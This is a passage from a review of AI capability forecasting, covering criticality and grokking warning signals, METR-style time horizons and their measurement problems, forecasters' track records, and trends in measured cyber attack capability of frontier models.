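In both tasks D passes through 1 at the transition, though in opposite directions. Wang interprets this as a phase transition with signs of self-organized criticality. The argument depends on D crossing 1 rather than on the value itself, because Wang also found a D of 1 after replacing the gradient with independent random numbers.

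There are two reasons to doubt the sandpile interpretation. Wang invented the links between parameters, so the avalanches measure patterns in the gradient, not cascades that occur in ordinary training. In the XOR study, the redistributed gradient also fed back into training. Removing this feedback changed D by up to 0.11 for XOR and 0.14 for modular addition, which is not small compared with the shifts of 0.30 and 0.20 that Wang reports.

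Wang also acknowledges that avalanche sizes in any one network span less than 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30), which is too narrow a range to fit a power law reliably. XOR has only four possible inputs and no separate test set, so learning it isn't grokking in the usual sense. Wang describes the event as a "brief critical reorganization" rather than a lasting state, partly because a related change in the parameters lasted only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). These networks pass through their critical state once, unlike a sandpile, which returns to its critical state after every avalanche.

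Wang proposes D, a slope calculated across networks of several sizes, as an early warning of grokking. At epoch 100, D was 1.02 for networks that later grokked and 1.75 for those that never did, and the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before the jump in test scores. But a developer can't calculate D from a single run. The crossing in D is also visible only after Wang aligns the runs so that grokking falls at time zero, which requires knowing when grokking happened.

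### Criticality of signals inside a network

Several other studies claim that neural networks operate near a different kind of critical point, which concerns how a signal's strength changes as it passes through the network's layers. If each of 100 layers makes the signal 5% stronger, it comes out about 130 times as strong as it went in. If each makes it 5% weaker, less than 1% is left. The critical point is between these two cases, where the signal keeps about the same strength.

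The best evidence for a power law comes from untrained networks. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) recorded about four million avalanches, or runs of layers in which the signal stays stronger than it was at the start, in networks of 3,000 layers. The avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude. This criticality was not self-organized, because the researchers adjusted the spread of the starting weights for each network width until the plots were as straight as possible.

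In other experiments, Ghavasieh and colleagues found that 300-layer networks learned to recognize handwritten digits if their starting weights put them near the balance point, and often failed otherwise. Inputs of normal strength push a network away from the exact critical point, so the researchers call the useful region "quasi-critical". They do not generally expect networks to stay there after training.

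*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) makes a stronger claim about trained networks. Among 80 image-recognition models, the more accurate ones were closer to the balance point, although all of them were on the side where signals grow. This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. A better comparison kept the same designs but improved the training recipe, which raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points and moved most models closer to balance. The recipe could still have caused the two changes separately.

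A year later, the same researchers found that ordinary training pushed networks with nine hidden layers away from the critical point, so the networks did not organize themselves into a critical state (*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel, 2026). A rule that adjusted each neuron's connections according to that neuron's activity could hold the networks near the critical point, but the more strongly the researchers applied it, the worse the networks recognized digits. The rule ignores the task, so the harm may come from its interference with learning rather than from criticality.

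Even conclusive evidence of critical signals would not show that capabilities arrive in avalanches, because signals cross the layers every time a network runs, while a new ability may appear once in months of training. To test for that, researchers would need a long list of capability gains whose sizes span several orders of magnitude, and none of these studies collected one. Test scores would be a poor measure of size, since gains of one to 100 points span only two orders of magnitude.

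### Warning signs before grokking

The test score jumps during grokking, but the network may have been changing steadily for some time before that. Yang cites 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how a small transformer did modular addition after grokking it. It had learned to represent numbers as waves and add them using trigonometry. The researchers then went back through the checkpoints and measured how much of this method the network had learned at each one. These hidden progress measures improved gradually, well before the test score jumped. The researchers needed the finished network to know what to measure, so they could explain the jump only after it had happened.

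Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes a signal that does not require knowing the solution. It measures how far apart two copies of a network end up when, from the same starting point, one is updated on a batch of training examples A and then a batch B, and the other on B and then A. The order makes no difference if the gradient is much the same everywhere nearby, but the more the gradient varies, the further apart the two results are. Xu's method gives a warning when this distance, suitably scaled, is more than ten times its starting level and also above a fixed minimum.

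Xu set this rule in earlier work on modular arithmetic, before applying it to two new tasks, which makes the test fairer than most. In one task, networks turned commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions, and in the other they kept count of open brackets. The networks had 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters. Of 29 runs, 27 grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in at least 25 of those.

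The alarm gives little idea of when grokking will happen. Three runs of the bracket task had the same settings but different random seeds:

| Alarm at step | Grokking at step | Warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 | 15,500 |

The run with the earliest alarm grokked last. Xu reports that the length of the warning follows a power law in the time of grokking, with a nearly perfect fit on the command task. But the length of the warning is the time of grokking minus the time of the alarm. When the alarm comes early, this is almost the same as the time of grokking, so a close fit is unsurprising. The power law also depends on the time of grokking, which is unknown when the alarm goes off.

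False alarms are also a problem. In modular-arithmetic runs that never grokked, Xu's measure still grew 30 to 50 times, well past the tenfold part of the test. A finer measure, which checks whether the difference between the two results lines up with what the network is learning, stayed flat in bracket runs without weight decay and might help distinguish false alarms from real ones.

Xu also found some evidence that the signal is connected to the cause of grokking. Suppressing the updates associated with the signal delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. Amplifying the signal brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500 in the bracket task, but had no effect in modular arithmetic.

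### The bifurcation account

Yang offers a much earlier signal, based on bifurcation theory. A network produces a list of internal numbers for each input. Yang treats each list as a point in space and fits a set of movable cluster centres to the points. While the points are close together, the centres all sit at the average of the points. Once the points spread out enough in some direction, this arrangement becomes unstable and the centres split up. Yang takes the split as the moment when distinct concepts can begin to form.

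The tipping point has a simple formula. Let β be the precision of the clusters, which is one divided by their variance, and let λ be the variance of the points in the direction where they vary most. The centres can split when β is greater than

β_c = 1/λ

If λ is 4, for example, the critical precision β_c is 0.25. A developer can track the ratio β/β_c during training without labelled test data.

In the transformer that learned addition modulo 97, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, nearly 8,900 steps before grokking. But this doesn't help predict which runs will grok, because the ratio passed 1 in every run, including three without weight decay that never grokked. If Yang is right, any critical slowing down would also occur around step 37, so a developer watching for it just before the jump in test scores would miss it.

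Weight decay provides the useful information about timing. Yang found that the wait is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so weakening it tenfold makes the wait about 17 times longer. The measured averages were 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1 and 147,000 at 0.1. Yang fitted this formula to all six settings, so it has not yet predicted a new transition. The claim that networks never grok without weight decay also needs a longer test, because Yang stopped the runs without it at 50,000 steps, when the networks with a weight decay of 0.1 had not grokked either.

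Yang's account is better at forecasting which concepts a sparse autoencoder will learn well. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for studying a language model. It learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with each feature standing for a recognizable concept. Yang trained one with 2,048 features on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. After 5% of the training, Yang ranked the features by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. At the end of training, the top tenth of that early ranking averaged 0.82 for consistency, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for random tokens. The ranking was therefore a forecast made 19,000 steps ahead, but only of the tool's features, since the language model itself didn't change.

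### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Grokking experiments use tiny networks that go through the same examples thousands of times. For language models, researchers have had more success predicting sudden changes by finding an easier version of the task on which weak models already show some progress.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues make the task easier for the model by giving it extra training on that task (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). Patel, Reddy and colleagues measure how well a model follows an expert's solution instead of asking it to produce one (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026). van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues give the model hints (*Hinted Scaling Laws*, 2026).

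| Method | Results used for the forecast | What it forecast | Lead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters | the loss at which an ability appears in models with 7 and 13 billion | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | less than 0.1 in loss |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | first 80,000 training steps of a model with 7 billion parameters | the same model's scores at 1.4 million steps | 18 times the compute | 2.4 percentage points on average |
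| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations | the score of a model trained with 10²³ | 1,000 times the compute | less than 3 percentage points |

In all three tests, the researchers left the target model's results out of the fit, but that model already existed. These tests are stronger evidence than explanations after the fact and weaker evidence than forecasts registered in advance.

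**Fine-tuning.** Snell and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear earlier. They fitted the loss E at which the ability appears to the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k(log D)^a + C

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.0 with 400. If that threshold keeps falling by 0.1 for each tenfold cut in data, the ability should appear at a loss of about 1.8 with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

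The method worked on four tests, but it could forecast further ahead on some than on others. On the MMLU exam, it could forecast the performance of models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute. The limit was 3.9 times for grade-school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for everyday knowledge. Developers often increase compute by larger factors from one generation of models to the next.

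Snell and colleagues also made one forecast about a model that did not exist. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of a set of hard programming problems. The researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data. The error of 0.1 in the table is fairly large by comparison, since the whole step from 70 to 325 billion parameters corresponds to only about 0.15 in loss.

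**Proxy metrics.** A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a correct solution. Patel and colleagues run the model on an expert's solution and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. They calculate 80 such proxy metrics and choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of training.

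On ten multiple-choice tests, forecasts from the proxy were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five tests, so its main advantage was avoiding large errors. These results come from a single model, OLMo-3-7B. Patel and colleagues did not forecast its scores on hard reasoning problems, where a sudden rise from near zero would be most interesting.

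The most impressive advance warning comes from giving a model hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried revealing the start of a worked solution, revealing the whole solution with random words hidden, and letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. With half the words of a solution visible, Delphi models trained with as little as 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7% on grade-school mathematics. Without hints, Delphi models stayed close to zero until about 10²² operations.

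Scores rose smoothly with both compute and hints, and one formula could describe the two together:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help and S is an S-curve from 0 to 1. F, L and A set the floor and ceiling. Because C and H are added together, more help can make up for less compute. If showing a model another 20 percentage points of the solution helped as much as ten times the compute, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations and shown 60% of the solution would score about the same as a model trained with 10²³ and shown none of it.

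Van Adrichem and colleagues made the 1,000-fold forecast with the stronger model's help. Their forecast was within 3 points of the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after they added models of up to 10²² operations.

The forecasts were more accurate when they averaged over several random seeds. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the smaller models with three seeds each. Over nine forecasts that started from different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when the forecasts used only the original seed at each size.

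Hints could therefore make some sudden abilities weather-like, but only for tasks with a known solution or a stronger model to help. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried the method on safety tests. For long tasks with many steps, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, which only works if a successful attempt already exists.

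## Capability trends over calendar time

Governments and companies also want to know when AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, will be able to do a week's work without help. The best-known attempt to predict this is a chart by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date.

### How METR computes a time horizon

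A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If there are no usable times for a task, an expert usually estimates one.
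3. The model attempts each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 40% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a tenth of its 50% horizon.

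A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than a colleague who knows the code. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

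### A shrinking doubling time

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
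| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised task set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But the trend was already accelerating on the old tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

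### Testing the seven-month trend

The March 2025 trend is old enough to check. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released in April, each led METR's chart in early 2025. METR's revised estimates put their horizons at 60 and 121 minutes. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which took the lead with an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (METR, 2026). The table projects the two earlier models' horizons forward to that month.

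| Starting model | Months to February 2026 | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Measured | Measured divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 3.3 hours | 12 hours | 3.7 |
| o3 | 10 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours | 2.2 |

Both forecasts were much too low, but forecasts of no change would have been worse, too low by factors of 12 and 6. The seven-month trend predicted about half of the doublings that occurred.

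The measured figure is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which excludes the lower forecast and barely includes the higher one. METR also recalculated the figure without the publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, and got 7 hours 11 minutes, still above both forecasts.

Extrapolating from only the recent data would have given better forecasts. METR had noted in March 2025 that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, though only six models supported this. A doubling time of four months gives forecasts of 8 and 11.4 hours. However, the data at the time did not show that the recent rate was the right one to extend.

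This choice matters more for longer forecasts. Starting from the same point, forecasts with doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months differ by a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two. Nine months of growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives 29 hours at the slower rate and 68 at the faster one. A working week of about 40 hours lies between them, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

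### How reliable the measurements are

The choice of tasks is the largest source of error. METR estimates that a different selection could often double or halve a horizon. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When it compared experts' estimates with actual times on other tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time.

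Better performance can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. The 80% horizon depends on the same two parameters, so METR (2026) cautions that improvement on hard tasks can lower it. Since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

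*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) checks whether longer tasks are harder for AI by as much as METR's curve assumes. It estimates the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then compares it with the time humans take. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

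Nguyen and Fithian's time horizons predicted results on held-out tasks better than those from the standard method. They also calculated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use minutes, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's original chart. The trend therefore seems to track ability well, even where its conversion into human time is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than 30 hours.

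ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in measuring the time humans take on tasks affect the horizons much more than the doubling time, which never changed by more than 10%. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

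If every horizon is too short by the same factor, correcting the error moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times changes the date of any milestone by about four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it distorts the doubling time. This would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, making long tasks look too short compared with easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done so.

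A stable doubling time for past AI models also doesn't establish the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a particular date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the revised data, and their forecasts differ greatly even though they fit the past about equally well.

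### Combined indices

A single set of tasks can't track progress once models pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by linking many benchmarks to put models on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index uses item-response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who sat different exams. The index gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-curve as its ability increases relative to the test's difficulty.

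Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, while model B scores 88% and 50%. On a standard S-curve, a score of 88% means the model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by two units. B is therefore two units more able than A, and the new benchmark is two units harder than the old one. If model C scores 88% on the new benchmark, it is four units above A, even if it was never tested on the old one.

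The index can continue as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, but its units have no meaning outside the index. To say what a ten-point gain would let a model do, a forecaster has to convert it into another measure, such as a time horizon, and the conversion adds error.

### Horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on tasks their staff give to AI. Faisal reports that Naam used these data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam then converted the same models' scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons and got figures 33 and 41 times longer.

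METR measures its horizons on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, and has never presented them as a measure of ordinary office work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Faisal describes a new METR test in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

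Some critics of Naam's argument have pointed to impossible tasks, which can greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the tasks staff hand over cannot be done as described. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, this makes the measured horizon ten times shorter, with no change in the model's ability. A modest share of impossible tasks could account for most of a 33-fold gap.

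Naam also found that the gap is growing, and Faisal puts the increase at about threefold since June. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain this, because it would shorten every horizon by the same factor. Staff may be giving models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The benchmark side of the comparison is also weak, because Naam's converted figure had reached 26.7 hours by September, well beyond the range METR considers reliable.

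If time horizons on real work double as fast as the ones METR measures, a 33-fold gap between the two is a delay of about 18 months. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly, the delay gets longer every year and METR's chart is a poor guide to when AI will do such work. A few months of data from two companies aren't enough to tell which is true.

### What drives the trend

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, and outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues estimated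 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's result with about a sixth of the compute.

Unlike a scaling law, a capability trend depends on how often researchers find better training methods and how much money companies spend. No known equation governs either, so forecasters assume that discoveries will continue at the recent rate.

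That rate could rise if AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to company data. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI helping to build better AI). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

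### The forecasters' record

People who use judgement as well as trend lines have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record at the time was about five hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

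In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

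When a weather service finds that its forecasts are always two degrees too cold, it can add two degrees. AI forecasters could likewise raise their estimates, but they have much less evidence that the same correction will work next time. These forecasts all cover the same 18 months, and one unexpected acceleration could have made nearly all of them wrong, so the dozens of misses are closer to a single bad forecast than to dozens of independent ones.

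### Does progress come in heavy-tailed jumps?

A doubling time is a useful summary if progress consists of many steps of similar size. If a few enormous jumps account for most of it, as the largest earthquakes account for most of the energy released, the average rate over a quiet period is a poor guide to the next few years. Matt Runchey proposes a test in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, which applies Per Bak's theory of self-organized criticality to AI. Researchers would collect the individual jumps and study how their sizes are distributed, rather than look for the curve that fits the trend.

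If the sizes of capability jumps cluster around a typical value, fitting curves to the trend makes sense. If they follow a power law, forecasters should estimate the odds of a large jump instead of its date. The sizes might also follow another heavy-tailed distribution, such as a log-normal, which would suggest a different mechanism.

Runchey sets four requirements. The data must include at least a few hundred jumps, and their sizes must span two or three orders of magnitude. The pushes that drive the system must be roughly interchangeable, like grains of sand, and the measure of size must mean the same thing throughout. Runchey considers three possible data sets, and none meets all four requirements.

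| Data set | Number of jumps | Range of sizes | Interchangeable pushes | Consistent measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records on benchmarks | thousands | probably wide enough | no, competition differs between new and old benchmarks | no, gains shrink as scores near 100% |
| Largest gain during each doubling of training compute | 25 to 30 since about 2010 | unclear | only among networks of similar design | only with a benchmark suite that stays the same |
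| New abilities reaching the public, such as the release of ChatGPT | about a dozen | seems wide | nobody has defined the push | none agreed |

Benchmark records are plentiful, but the sizes of their jumps depend on when researchers introduced each benchmark, because models scoring 30% have more room to improve than models scoring 95%. Compute is a better-defined driving force, but the neural networks of the 1980s have little in common with today's, and restricting the data to transformers leaves about eight years and 15 to 30 of the largest training runs. Runchey says the huge range of compute meets the second requirement at first glance, but the test requires gains of widely varying sizes, and a steady increase in compute could produce gains of about the same size. Public releases come closest to what people mean by a jump, but nobody has a unit for measuring how much each release changed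 the world.

METR's time horizons allow a small version of the test. Leaving out a few models that led briefly, the longest horizon rose from 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 121 (o3), 214 (GPT-5), 320 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 719 (Claude Opus 4.6). These four steps are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, so the largest is only twice the smallest. But four steps drawn from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 would be at least this similar 27% of the time.

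The result also depends on the unit. In minutes, the same four steps are 61, 93, 106 and 399, so the last looks like a large jump. Doublings don't measure ability evenly either, given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

Less formal evidence is mixed on whether progress comes in jumps. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reports somewhat faster progress than before and no very large jumps. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's Anthropic data, suggests a substantial jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With so few models, a steeper trend without a jump is hard to rule out.

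Even a clear result for time horizons or capability indices would not settle how predictable individual abilities are. Both combine results from many tasks and, like training loss, can hide a sudden gain on one of them.

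## Dangerous capabilities, with cyber attack as the test case

Cyber attack is the dangerous capability with the best record of measurements. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a test system, and several groups have run such tests on successive generations of models. Their results give some idea of whether a dangerous ability arrives about when the trend suggests or surprises forecasters.

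### The AI Security Institute's series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures cyber ability by time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks that involve finding and using weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The main results use a success rate of 80%, rather than METR's usual 50%, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

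In November 2025, AISI estimated that the longest horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Over a year, horizons become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both came out in April, were far above either trend line. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

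Other researchers have made similar estimates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes one from June 2025, and *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (The Decoder) reports on a later study by the firm Lyptus Research.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
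| AISI, February 2026 (since late 2024) | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research (since 2019) | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research (since 2024) | 50% | 5.7 months |

The doubling times agree better than the horizons. Peters put the best models of June 2025 at 6 minutes. With a doubling time of five months, that would grow to about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus put two models from around that date at roughly three hours. Most of this tenfold gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and the testing (Peters gave each model a single attempt), so a forecaster should not measure growth from one group's starting point to another group's later result.

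AISI's series also has weak points. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt. A model that always passes 80% of tasks that long and always fails the rest would still pass six randomly chosen ones 26% of the time. Perfect scores on six tasks are therefore weak evidence of where a model's horizon ends.

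Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit probably hides some of the growth, because AISI also found that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. The February estimate doesn't depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI did not offer either trend line as a forecast, but anyone who had used them that way would have expected too little progress both times, as forecasters did with METR's trend.

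### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, on 7 April 2026. It estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Within weeks, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). No earlier model had completed the attack. Some sceptics took the near tie as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated.

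Part of the disagreement was about which version of Mythos Preview people meant. Those first results came from an early checkpoint. When AISI tested a newer one, it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only 10 runs each, two equally good models with nine successes between them would produce a split at least this favourable to Mythos Preview about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model. A chart with one point per release can therefore miss such a jump.

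Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index. Scores had risen along a straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview scored what the line would have reached about seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line (1 to 5 months).

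It is fairly clear from the interval that Mythos Preview was early, but how early is uncertain. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model three months ahead can handle tasks 1.6 times as long as expected, and a model 13 months ahead can handle tasks 6.8 times as long. The slope of the line is also uncertain because it covers little more than a year of models. Scores on several of the benchmarks were close to the maximum, and Epoch could see the gap between the two models partly because researchers had recently released harder tests.

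### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch distinguished between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which is a way of using a known flaw to make the software do something its owners don't allow. Discussions of Mythos Preview often conflated these two skills. An attacker needs both. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploit development, where the jump was clear.

No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the flaws companies reported. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 large software organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 in July, around five times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

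These counts depend on how hard people look as well as how good the model is. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models. If a company searches three times as much code with a tool no better than last year's, it may well report three times as many flaws. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give old and new models the same budget and the same code.

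A few cases suggest that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

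### The argument that progress was on trend

In June 2026, Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee that the new models' cyber abilities were not a sudden jump. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), relies on two pieces of evidence.

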